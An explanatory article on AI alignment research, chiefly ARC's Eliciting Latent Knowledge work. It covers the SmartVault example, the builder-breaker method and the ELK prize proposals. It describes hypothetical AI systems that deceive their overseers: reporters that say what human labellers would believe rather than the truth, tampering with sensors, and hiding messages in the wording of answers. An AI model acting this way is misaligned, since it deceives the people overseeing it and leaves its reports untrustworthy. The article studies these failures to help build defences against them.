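# Counterexamples that rule out whole families of AI alignment proposals

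## What is a counterexample to an alignment proposal?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. An alignment proposal, or scheme, is a method for training or checking an AI system so that it does. It specifies which data the developers collect, what they reward, which algorithm they run, and what they inspect before deployment. Every proposal rests on the claim that developers who follow it will get the system they wanted. A counterexample describes a situation, consistent with what is known, in which developers follow the proposal correctly and still get a bad result.

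The idea of a counterexample comes from mathematics, where the number 2 refutes the claim that all primes are odd. Counterexamples are harder to use in alignment because the systems that worry researchers most may not exist yet, a proposal is rarely as precise as a theorem, and a determined critic can imagine a disaster for any proposal. People who argue this way therefore need rules about which imagined disasters count. The standard reference is the set of rules that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation. They spend most of the paper proposing solutions to a single problem and showing how they fail.

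### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, which combine in too many complicated ways, so an AI system operates them.

The vault's control system is built around a machine-learning model called the predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People watch these forecast videos and judge whether the outcome looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast looks best. Nobody has to understand the actions, so the system can stop robberies that the vault's owner wouldn't understand.

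The system can also choose a plan that loses the diamond. Some action sequences replace the diamond with a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The forecast video for such a plan looks perfect, so people approve it and the search selects it, even though no part of the system is malicious.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them, but they don't rely on them. This is partly because a sophisticated enough plan might get round any number of sensors, and partly because continually adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system seems unstable. Sending a person in to look doesn't solve the problem either, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report.

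If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, something in its internal computation must reflect the tampering, even though the video does not. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report information it holds internally, including facts its human overseers cannot check. ARC's approach adds a reporter, a second output attached to the same network, which answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A "no" would be reason enough to reject the plan, even if the owner never learned how the theft worked.

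Training might produce either of two reporters. The direct translator states in human terms what the predictor has worked out. The human simulator gives the answer a person would give after seeing the same video and actions. If a plan ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. Both terms are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) defines them in the same way, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the whole problem in formal causal diagrams.

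### One round of the game

ARC describes its method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes how that training could fail. The ELK report begins by testing the proposal most people would try first.

The builder suggests training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so anyone who watches the video and the actions can follow everything that happens. The AI sometimes tries to tamper with the sensors, but so clumsily that the human labellers always notice. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers every easy question correctly will keep answering honestly when the questions get hard. This could work because the predictor already has an internal model of the situation, and translating from that model may be the most natural way to produce answers.

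The breaker now describes a test case, a world in which the proposal might fail. The breaker only needs to specify the details that bear on the proposal, which here are how the predictor makes its forecasts and how the labellers reach their answers. The breaker supposes that each uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of its values, given the values of the variables it depends on. Once you fix the variables you have observed, you can calculate probabilities for all the others. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, and infers the rest of its net, including the second part of the video. The labellers see both parts of the video and the actions, and infer the rest of their own net, which contains different variables from the predictor's.

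The builder says which reporter training should produce in that world. Suppose the predictor's net has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human net has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The wanted reporter, the direct translator, looks through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human variable to match. It does the same for every other human variable and reads its answer off the result, regardless of what the video looks like.

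The breaker then describes the bad behaviour, which is that of another reporter that training could produce. This reporter, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions and draws the conclusions the labellers would draw from them. It gives the same answers as the direct translator on the training questions, because the labellers were right on those questions. The two therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Their answers differ only later, when a stronger AI operates the vault and finds plans that people cannot see through.

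*The builder's challenge.* The builder may now argue that the scenario is implausible, for example by demanding more detail and finding an inconsistency in it, or by showing that training would produce the wanted reporter after all. If the argument works, the breaker has to find a new test case; otherwise, the builder has to find a new proposal. Christiano and colleagues admit that it is "not obvious" which reporter gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would find, so the builder loses this round. The human simulator is also a problem for many other proposals.

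The breaker can't use every conceivable counterexample. Christiano and colleagues set aside reporters that answer correctly except in the year 2022, when they say "banana", because they expect ordinary techniques for discouraging needlessly odd models to deal with them. The players usually leave some steps informal, as mathematicians do, but either side can demand precision. If a vague counterexample proves hard to make precise, they take that as a sign that they have relied too much on intuition.

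In later rounds, the builder can learn from each defeat. Suppose the builder asks another AI to design an experiment that would expose tampering, perhaps by X-raying the room. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano points out that the experiment could itself tamper with the vault and produce alarming evidence when nothing was wrong. The builder can respond by counting steps. Exposing old tampering ought to take fewer actions than tampering from scratch, so the owner should suspect any state in which a short sequence of actions makes things look bad. The breaker can then describe an AI whose tampering takes 10*N* + 100 steps to carry out and *N* steps to undo. If *N* is 10, the tampering takes 200 steps and undoing it takes 10, so the owner catches it. But the AI can choose a much larger *N*. Once *N* is large enough, undoing the tampering takes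 longer than a fresh attempt would, so the most thoroughly corrupted vault looks the safest.

### What the breaker has to show

To win the round, the breaker has to argue that the model answered badly despite knowing better, since a model might also answer badly out of ignorance or confusion. Christiano and colleagues break this requirement into three conditions.

The model must understand the question. They suggest it would be enough for the model to predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarified the terms. A model that can predict what people will say about diamonds, and about things being "still in the room", has what it needs to answer whether the diamond is still in the room.

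In a counterexample, the reporter's answer must be unambiguously wrong. The question should usually be about something concrete in the world, and the situation should be a central case of its kind. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is a central case of robbery. Replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not, so a wrong answer about it would prove little. People need not be able to check the answer. The Alignment Research Center explains in the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, its announcement of the work, that there can be a plain fact about whether the diamond stayed put even when nothing a human could do would reveal it. The method of theft may also be beyond human comprehension, as long as the outcome is not.

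The model must also know that its answer is wrong. This condition is the hardest to define, and ARC has no formal definition of knowledge. Instead, it looks for cases where the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while reporting that the event did not happen. In an appendix, ARC makes this more precise: some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact, and that tracking should be part of the reason the model predicts well. For example, a model meets this condition if it predicts a diamond on screen because a fake will be on the pedestal, but not if it predicts the diamond by luck.

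These conditions exclude some failures. Suppose an AI attributes influenza to viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample, because the human idea of miasma is too vague to settle what the right answer would be. The paper acknowledges that "no ambiguity" also lacks a precise definition, and that human judgement is the final arbiter. That would be a serious weakness if close calls were common, but the paper reports none so far, because existing proposals fail in cases where the failure is clear without a definition. That seems right for the fake diamond, though the paper allows that its existing counterexamples may have unnoticed faults.

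### Why an invented world will do

The breaker does not have to show that a test case is likely. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network is likely to reason by running one enormous Bayes net, but they want a proposal to work whatever the predictor turns out to be like inside. Given that aim, any predictor that could exist is a fair test, and one that runs on a Bayes net is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible.

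The Alignment Research Center also gives some arguments that rest more on judgement. A messy, realistic predictor will probably do something like Bayes-net inference at least some of the time, so a solution will eventually have to handle it. It would also be strange for a reporter to be honest about a messy predictor but fail on a tidy one, where an honest answer is much easier to specify. And when the researchers tried other simple test cases, they found similar counterexamples in all of them. These arguments are not proof, because a proposal might succeed in practice thanks to some regularity of real networks that the invented world leaves out. The Center acknowledges that its approach could miss such proposals. The advantage is speed, since researchers can reject an idea on paper without building anything.

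All this depends on the worst-case standard, under which a proposal fails if it fails in any situation that nobody can exclude, however unlikely. ARC rejects an algorithm once it can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down". It does so because it fears that methods that work on AI systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop new ones. Christiano claims only that the failures he describes are possible, without estimating their probability, so under this standard the builder has to show that they are impossible. Not everyone accepts that a mere possibility should be enough to reject a proposal.

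Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public. Under the rules in its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal that did not solve the problem could still earn at least $5,000 if it withstood every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would have to find a new one. ARC's *ELK prize results* records 197 entries and 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, which with honourable mentions came to $274,000. No one won the top prize of $50,000. Entrants converged on the same ideas more than ARC had expected, and ARC grouped the proposals into families by the counterexamples they faced.

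## What separates a counterexample to one scheme from a counterexample to a whole family?

Some of the Alignment Research Center's objections to the contest entries defeated a whole group of schemes that seemed quite different, while others applied to only one version of an idea and stopped applying once somebody changed a detail. We can state this difference exactly with a little notation.

Here *s* is a scheme, *F* is a family of schemes, and *w* is a world, meaning a test case of the sort the breaker describes. Fails(*s*, *w*) means *w* is a counterexample to *s*. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and ∈ means "in".

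| Claim | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme level | ∃*w* Fails(*s*, *w*) | There is a world in which this scheme fails. |
| Family level, weaker form | ∀*s* ∈ *F* ∃*w* Fails(*s*, *w*) | For every scheme in the family, there is a world in which it fails. |
| Family level, stronger form | ∃*w* ∀*s* ∈ *F* Fails(*s*, *w*) | There is one world in which every scheme in the family fails. |

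The weaker claim about a family is that every scheme in it has a counterexample, possibly a different one for each scheme. The stronger claim is that a single counterexample defeats every scheme. The stronger claim implies the weaker one, just as a master key opens every lock in a building, but the reverse doesn't hold, because every lock can have a key without there being a master key.

Every scheme in a family can have a counterexample without any one counterexample defeating the whole family. As an invented example, suppose training picks whichever reporter is less complex, and the human simulator has a complexity of 1,000 units. Each scheme in the family adds a penalty of *c* units to the human simulator's complexity, to favor the direct translator. The scheme with penalty *c* fails in a world where the direct translator has a complexity of 1,001 + *c*, because the human simulator is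 still less complex. But no single world defeats every scheme, because whatever the direct translator's complexity is in that world, some scheme has a penalty large enough to make the human simulator more complex.

"Set the translator's complexity to 1,001 + *c*" is a recipe that produces, for any scheme in the family, a world in which that scheme fails. It works even for schemes that nobody has written down yet. The breaker in this example needs a recipe because the family has endless members, so the worlds can't be listed one by one. In practice, establishing the weaker form means supplying such a recipe.

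The contest rules of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contain something close to each form. ARC listed the features of the world that had defeated earlier ideas and asked that a new proposal work in a world with all of them at once. One feature is a predictor so large that translating its internal model is more complex than simulating a human, which defeats schemes that favour simple reporters. Another is a predictor with a very short description, which defeats schemes that favour reporters tied to one particular predictor, since a human simulator can easily check that it has the expected predictor and output nonsense if it doesn't. Christiano and colleagues use physics to illustrate how a model can be both huge and easy to describe, despite the apparent contradiction, since vast numbers of atoms obey the same few laws. The rules let a builder win by showing that some of the features can't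 hold together. Strictly, the list describes a template more than a single world, because the breaker can make several of the gaps in it as large as they like.

The rules also give the breaker a recipe, called "get what you train for", that produces a candidate counterexample to nearly any scheme. The breaker describes a model that chooses its outputs to minimise whatever quantity the scheme trains it to minimise. The breaker still has to show that this model behaves badly and that training could find it, which can be difficult. For example, if the scheme checks a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations, the candidate is a reporter that chooses its answers to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a reporter exists and would sometimes need less computation than an honest one, but they call their own argument "very far from watertight".

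### The premise sets the boundary

A family consists of all the proposals that share a stated premise. Friedl and colleagues formally state one for training strategies whose feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour. Most premises in this field are looser, and an objection can look narrow or broad depending on which premise it targets.

One proposal for catching a vault AI that tampers with its sensors is to train a model to predict what a sensor would show, given a description of it. Developers then show human judges the model's predictions for many sensors that nobody has installed, hoping that one will reveal the theft. The Alignment Research Center raises two worries about this proposal.

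One problem is that the training data includes only sensors that people really built. Given a description of a sensor that doesn't exist, an AI that has an accurate model of the world may detect that there is no such sensor, infer that something odd has happened to the dataset, and predict accordingly. A developer can avoid this problem by installing real extra cameras and hiding their readings from the AI during training.

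The other worry is that no sensor would help. The AI might secretly build tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with imitations. If somebody broke an egg to test the room, the machines would produce the crack and the yolk. Real cameras and experiments run afterwards would also fail, because all these schemes assume that some available observation would expose the tampering.

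You can test how far an objection reaches by changing the scheme's details, keeping its premise, and checking whether the objection still holds. Replacing imagined sensors with real ones answers the objection that the sensors don't exist, but it doesn't answer the objection about the tiny machines. Replacing cameras with seismographs doesn't answer that one either. The objection may have the stronger form if the same world still defeats the altered scheme, or the weaker form if the breaker has to build a new world but can follow the same steps.

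The test requires both sides to write down the premise first. Otherwise, the builder can present any change as a new idea, and the breaker can dismiss it as a detail. Even with the premise written down, an objection that survives five changes might not survive a sixth. It is safer to mark each fact about the scheme that the breaker's argument uses. If the only such fact is the premise, the argument covers every member of the family, just as a proof about an arbitrary triangle covers all triangles.

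In Christiano and colleagues' method, the breaker first tries to defeat a whole category of training strategies, and the builder adds details only if that proves difficult. Those details help the breaker because each one removes schemes that the counterexample would otherwise have to cover. This broad approach is also why they leave much of their own report unspecified. For example, they don't say which method of favouring simple reporters they have in mind, because they expect essentially all of them to fail in the same way.

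### Answers that change continuously

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should be continuous, so that they don't jump when the world has barely changed. The Alignment Research Center explains the idea with a robber who hides the theft of a diamond by raising a screen in front of the camera. The screen shows a film of the room with the diamond still there. The screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video, so nobody watching can see it move.

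The ninth and tenth attempts differ very little, and the direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both. The human simulator reports the diamond missing in attempts one to nine and then suddenly reports it safe. Its answers jump because people infer the state of the room from the picture, and a small change in the picture can greatly change what they infer, even when small changes in the room make only small changes in the picture. A training penalty on such jumps might therefore remove the human simulator and leave the direct translator.

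To apply the penalty, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious one is the change in the predictor's activations, the numbers its network computes to make a forecast. Developers could collect pairs of situations with nearly identical activations and penalise a reporter whose answers about the two differ widely. They might ask only about things that should vary smoothly, such as an object's position.

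The breaker replies with a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a set of sentences. Inserting "not" into "the diamond is in the vault" hardly alters what the predictor stores, but it reverses the fact, so an honest reporter's answer has to change abruptly. A human simulator can easily be smoother than the honest reporter, in which case the penalty pushes training toward the simulator.

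The sentence-storing predictor remains a problem even if a developer makes the penalty larger, chooses the pairs differently or asks other questions. The breaker's argument uses only the fact that the scheme treats nearness in activations as nearness in the world. Against schemes that share this premise, the objection comes close to the stronger form, since one sort of predictor causes trouble for all of them.

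Some builders would instead change the premise. They could train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for example by requiring that the camera image, or the state of the world a moment later, vary continuously with the activations. That excludes the sentence-storing predictor, so the breaker needs a different counterexample. ARC doubts that such a representation always exists. It also points out that the properties a developer would use to enforce smoothness can change abruptly. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can determine whether it clears a ridge or rolls back, which puts it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

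The objection rules out continuity measured by activations, but only casts doubt on continuity in general. ARC had neither seen nor found a definition of continuity under which the direct translator is smoother than the human simulator, and an unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than a counterexample.

### Answers that help another AI

Sixteen individuals or teams won prizes for versions of another idea, more than for any other. It grew out of a simpler proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary a lot with the predictor's state. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, so it should score badly. But a reporter can earn that reward without giving any useful information. It can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose a world that fits the video, then describe that world.

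The improved proposal rewards the reporter for giving useful answers. Developers train an auxiliary AI to use those answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations, and the reporter gets a higher reward the more its answers help. Honest answers seem to express what the predictor has worked out in a simple and usable form, while random ones would be hard for an auxiliary AI with limited computing power to use. Other entrants had the auxiliary AI predict future observations, or attack and defend the sensors. ARC grouped all these proposals together because they "face the same difficulty".

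The reporter can hide information in how it words an answer, a practice called steganography. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "on the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same thing to a person, but the choice between them can carry one bit. Ten such choices can pick out one of 1,024 messages, and the auxiliary AI can learn the code. The reporter can also hide information by answering arbitrarily when people are unsure of the truth. ARC believed that such channels are essentially always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to entries that these channels defeated.

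Entrants tried to patch this by stripping out everything except the meaning of an answer, or by allowing only a few possible answers, such as a plain "yes", so that the reporter couldn't manipulate the phrasing. They also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately.

Many worlds fit what the camera shows, so the reporter can still send a message through which one it describes. ARC's extreme example is the far side of the moon. The vault's video doesn't settle what is happening there, so a reporter could describe it in whatever way suits the code. Developers can stop asking about the moon, but they can't avoid every fact that the observations leave open. If people think tampering is possible, the video doesn't settle whether it occurred, and when the owner asks whether someone has tampered with the camera, the reporter's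 answer may be a piece of code.

The objection from phrasing is narrow by the test of varying details, because it depends on answers that leave the reporter a choice of words. The objection from unsettled facts is broader, because it challenges the premise that the answers most useful to another AI are the true ones. But it also requires the breaker to assume that encoding a message in a complete and consistent story about the world doesn't take too much computation. ARC granted that this was a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption", which is why entries that only this objection defeated won prizes.

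Four years later, researchers at Anthropic built something very close to the auxiliary-AI proposal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in English, and a third to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The describing model gets more reward when the rebuilt activations are closer to the originals, but this objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable.

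They checked for messages hidden in the phrasing by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training. They credit this to a warm start, in which both models first train on ordinary text summaries. Without it, some early runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. They think enough optimisation would probably produce steganography eventually.

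A tougher check scores the descriptions with a different rebuilding model, one that did not train alongside the describing model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses this check, and calls wording that only the original pair can use a "co-adapted private code". The new rebuilding model has had no chance to learn such a code, so a breaker who relies on hidden messages needs a further argument.

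Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation, and so allow it to be rebuilt, without describing it correctly. Similarly, "the man by the door in the red coat" can pick out the right man even if his coat is orange. The objection doesn't depend on hidden messages in the text, and it applies whenever successful reconstruction is used as a proxy for truth, however the developers restrict the wording.

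An experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggests that the gap can be wide. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers replaced the usual warm-start summaries with deliberately false ones. After training, the system recovered 68% of the variation in the activations, against 70% for a system with a normal start. An AI judge rated only 0.7% of its claims about the input text as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal system. The normal system's share was also low, and had fallen from 21% during the stage of training that rewards reconstruction.

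A few true fragments may explain most of the result. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system trained to describe only the end of the text did almost as well as one that described all of it. On larger models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the pattern was noisy. They also used the descriptions to trace a real fault, in which a model answered English prompts in Russian, to faulty training data. A description's usefulness to a second model evidently has some connection with its truth, but the experiment on Qwen shows that developers can't treat usefulness as proof of truth.

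### When are two counterexamples the same?

The contest's judges had to decide which counterexamples counted as new before they could award the prizes. One hard case involved schemes that limit how much of the predictor a reporter may use.

Christiano and colleagues had already considered one such limit. The predictor computes the course of events before it generates the video. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, whereas a human simulator seems to need the finished video. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation.

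The breaker describes a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and who will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. When the robber rigs the camera, the predictor can already infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe finishes earlier than an honest one, and it gives the wrong answer if the theft goes ahead.

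Several contest entries penalised how many activations a reporter reads, instead of how late they come. The breaker replies that a handful of activations may be enough to reveal what people will believe but too few to reveal what is true. The Alignment Research Center described this objection and the one to penalising late activations as "not technically the same counterexample, although they have identical structure", and found it a little ambiguous whether such entries deserved a prize.

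The two counterexamples describe different worlds. In one, people's beliefs take less computation to work out than the truth, and in the other they take fewer activations. But both follow the same recipe, which is to describe a situation where working out people's beliefs uses less of whatever the scheme penalises than working out the truth does. This recipe is the weaker form of a family-level counterexample. For a builder thinking of trying another penalty, it matters more than the difference between the worlds, because the new penalty will fail too unless it is no larger for working out the truth than for working out people's beliefs.

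The recipe is limited because it assumes that the reporter can choose where to look as it goes along. Some entrants restricted the reporter to reading a small, fixed set of activations for each question. ARC responded with a predictor that keeps a list of claims in its own internal language, where a fact's position depends on what the predictor detected first. A reporter that could read only fixed positions would miss most facts, whether or not it was honest. Letting it search would solve that but bring back the original objection.

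Other entrants gave the reporter a random selection of activations, hoping that some selections would allow translation but not simulation. If simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, nearly every selection large enough for translation may also allow simulation. ARC therefore covered this family by dividing it into free, fixed and random choice of activations and answering each in turn. It seldom had to decide whether two counterexamples with identical structure counted as the same, because most entries had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample.

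## How does the human simulator defeat every method that trains only on human-labelled answers?

The contest entries that rewarded useful answers, or penalised reading too much of the predictor, were attempts to get round one counterexample, the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues introduced it against a simple proposal to train a reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. It also applies to every method whose training signal depends only on the reporter's answers and on labels that people supply. Developers can hire more careful labellers, give them AI assistants or ask somebody better informed, but a reporter can still learn to imitate whatever process produces the labels.

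### What the two reporters compute

In the original test case, the predictor and the labellers reason with Bayes nets (networks of linked variables) that describe the world in different terms. The direct translator sets the labellers' variables to what people *should* believe given the predictor's inferences, while the human simulator sets them to what people *would* believe after watching the video.

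Christiano and colleagues also give a version precise enough to write as computer code. It is set in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor uses these rules to assign a probability to every possible history of the grid. It then discards the histories that don't fit its observations and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

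People in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, not the individual cells, and they explain the changing counts with a short list of objects. One of these, which they call D and players of the real game call a glider, has a size of five and moves diagonally.

Someone now asks how likely it is that a D is at a certain place and time. P(*w*) is the predictor's probability of a history *w*, and Q(*w*) is the probability that people would give to a D being there if they saw only the counts that *w* produces.

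- Direct translator's answer: the sum of P(*w*) over the histories in which the five-cell pattern really is there.
- Human simulator's answer: the sum of P(*w*) × Q(*w*) over all histories.

As an invented example, suppose that only two histories fit the observations. A real D produces the counts in one, which has probability 0.1, and some other arrangement of cells produces them in the other, which has probability 0.9. The counts are the same in both, and people who see them are 95% sure there is a D. The direct translator answers 0.1, while the human simulator answers 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.95.

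### Why the labels can't separate them

Developers collect *n* training examples. For example number *i*, write *t*ᵢ for the true answer, *o*ᵢ for what the labellers see, and *h*(*o*ᵢ) for the label they give after seeing it. The developers compare the reporter's answer *r*ᵢ with the label on each example and add up the results:

loss = ℓ(*r*₁, *h*(*o*₁)) + … + ℓ(*r*ₙ, *h*(*o*ₙ))

Here ℓ is any measure of error that is zero when the answer matches the label and positive when it doesn't.

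The human simulator gives the labellers' answer, *h*(*o*ᵢ), on every example, so every term in the sum is zero and no reporter can do better. The direct translator answers *t*ᵢ, at least where the predictor has worked out the truth. If every label is true, the direct translator's loss is also zero. If some labels are false, it incurs a loss on each of them and does worse than the human simulator.

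The result holds regardless of how many examples the developers collect, which questions they ask, how they choose the videos or which ℓ they use. The derivation uses only one fact about the method, which is that its loss compares answers with labels. This is a family-level result of the weaker form, because each labelling process *h* needs its own simulator, though all the simulators are built the same way.

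In an invented example, labellers watch 1,000 videos of the vault and record whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Thieves took it in 300 of the videos, and the labellers spot every theft, so both reporters agree with all 1,000 labels. Suppose instead that in 10 of those thefts the robber left a glass copy that fooled the labellers into recording that the diamond was still there. The direct translator answers "no" in those 10 cases and is marked wrong each time, while the human simulator answers "yes" and still agrees with every label.

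The owner then puts a stronger AI in charge of the vault. Of its next 1,000 plans, 20 steal the diamond in ways that nobody could detect from the video.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with 1,000 correct labels | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreements when 10 labels are wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Undetectable thefts reported, out of 20 | 20 | 0 |

If the same labellers check the answers for the 1,000 new videos, they won't find the problem, because they will agree with the human simulator every time and mark the direct translator wrong in 20 cases. There may be more than 20 such cases, because the vault's control system searches for plans that people will approve, and they will approve an undetectable theft if the human simulator answers their questions.

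The derivation assumes that the reporter can find out what the labellers saw and work out what people conclude from it. The first is easy, since the predictor forecasts the video. For the second, the reporter could borrow the predictor's model of human behaviour, but Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this. Even if developers cut off access to that model, the reporter could learn to model people by itself, and that might still be simpler than translating an alien predictor.

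The labellers' mistakes also have to follow a pattern. If a labeller presses the wrong key ten times at random, the human simulator can't predict when, so it gets the same ten examples wrong as the direct translator and they tie again. Friedl and colleagues include this condition in their formal version, which considers "robustly capable" agents, roughly those that do well on the training objective across a range of situations. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent simulates the evaluation instead of answering honestly. The theorem is weaker if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training. In that case, training that doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another *may* produce the simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the choice in this situation to a coin flip.

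### Better labels from the same people

Since labelling mistakes give the simulator its advantage, an obvious response is to remove them, and Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about doing so. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better, so that labellers' arbitrary habits don't affect training. They could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and drop the example if people become unsure. They could also look for the few examples that have an unusual influence on the reporter's behaviour in confusing situations, and relabel those carefully.

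The labels can contain very few mistakes. A reporter that needs a billion examples might require an error rate below one in a billion, while one that learns from 10,000 can tolerate any rate well below one in 10,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier described essentially the same counterexample, focusing on these mistakes. Christiano and colleagues treated them as secondary because, even with perfect labels, the human simulator would fit the training data as well as an honest reporter.

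The tie can still help if training has a built-in preference for the direct translator. If that preference is equivalent to five mistakes, the direct translator wins by five when the labels are perfect but loses to the human simulator by five when ten labels are wrong. Without such a preference, either could win even with perfect labels.

### Asking the person who planned the theft

Careful checking doesn't help with thefts that the labellers can't recognise, so the builder looks for someone who can. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video using their knowledge of what the plan was for.

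Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and builds the plan around number 9. Somebody watching the video thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer disagrees with the label, while the direct translator agrees with it, so the data now favour the honest reporter.

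The observer would have understood the operator's plan after an explanation, so the breaker responds with a better simulator. This reporter uses the same human concepts as the observer but applies them far more thoroughly, checking all hundred vulnerabilities. Perfect inference would take too much computation. For example, nobody could recover an operator's encrypted message by trying every possibility. Christiano and colleagues therefore settle for a reporter that does the best inference it can.

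This reporter will sometimes miss tampering, but no training example now favours the direct translator over it. If the predictor correctly forecast the misleading video, it had presumably identified the vulnerability, and the reporter can identify it too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the direct translator has nothing to translate and also gets the answer wrong.

In deployment, the vault AI finds an attack that uses innocuous-looking conditions to corrupt the computer's memory. The attack depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows, so the thorough simulator, which is limited to human concepts, doesn't report it. A human operator who carried out this plan would have hit on it by luck and would be as surprised as anybody watching, so a model trained on operators' labels need not assume that the operator understood it. Christiano and colleagues admit that luck isn't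 the most likely explanation of such a plan, but they think a model could still generalise this way because training included nothing so improbable. The most likely explanation might be worse, for example that somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is making the decisions.

### Giving the labellers AI assistants

The transistor attack works because people lack a piece of knowledge, so the builder tries to supply it. AI assistants would help people test hypotheses, run experiments and learn. These better-informed people would then operate the vault and label the results.

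Keeping the assistants honest is a separate problem. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, people and AI helpers break a hard task into smaller and smaller parts until a person can check each one. Debate has its own failures, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that methods like these work as well as anyone could hope.

The new labels cover any attack that people can understand with this help, and a reporter limited to the old human concepts gets some of them wrong. The reporter that replaces it simulates the improved labellers, doing the best inference it can with the best model of the world that people and their assistants can build. The Alignment Research Center explains that this is what it really means by the human simulator: a model of the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps people train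 another, and so on.

The danger of this simulator depends on what the improved labellers would still miss. A simulator of labellers who never made mistakes would be harmless, because it would always tell the truth. The breaker therefore has to argue that the improved labellers would still miss something, and that argument depends on cost.

Gradient descent adjusts the predictor's parameters until it forecasts well, whether or not anyone understands the result. People improve their picture of the world through changes they understand. Nothing guarantees that these two processes produce the same knowledge for the same effort. A future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation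 than training the vault AI with no safeguards, so that nobody has an economic reason to skip the safeguards. With so little extra computation, the labellers' understanding may never match the predictor's model of the world.

A builder has more possible replies here than in the earlier rounds. Christiano and colleagues call the efficiency gap plausible and would accept a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. ARC also says that a simulator of the improved labellers might be too slow or too complex, or might answer every question correctly, but it thinks a builder would need a new argument to show this.

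### When the diamond drops out of the model

If gradient descent learns more efficiently than people do, perhaps people could adopt what it learns. Imitative generalisation is a speculative method for doing this. Developers train an AI to predict the forecasts people would make after each possible change to their model of the world, then search for the change that leads to the best forecasts. People then use the resulting model to operate the vault and label the videos, with AI help if the model is too large for them to take in. They would understand the transistor attack, and a simulator of labellers who had learned only by ordinary science would mispredict their labels.

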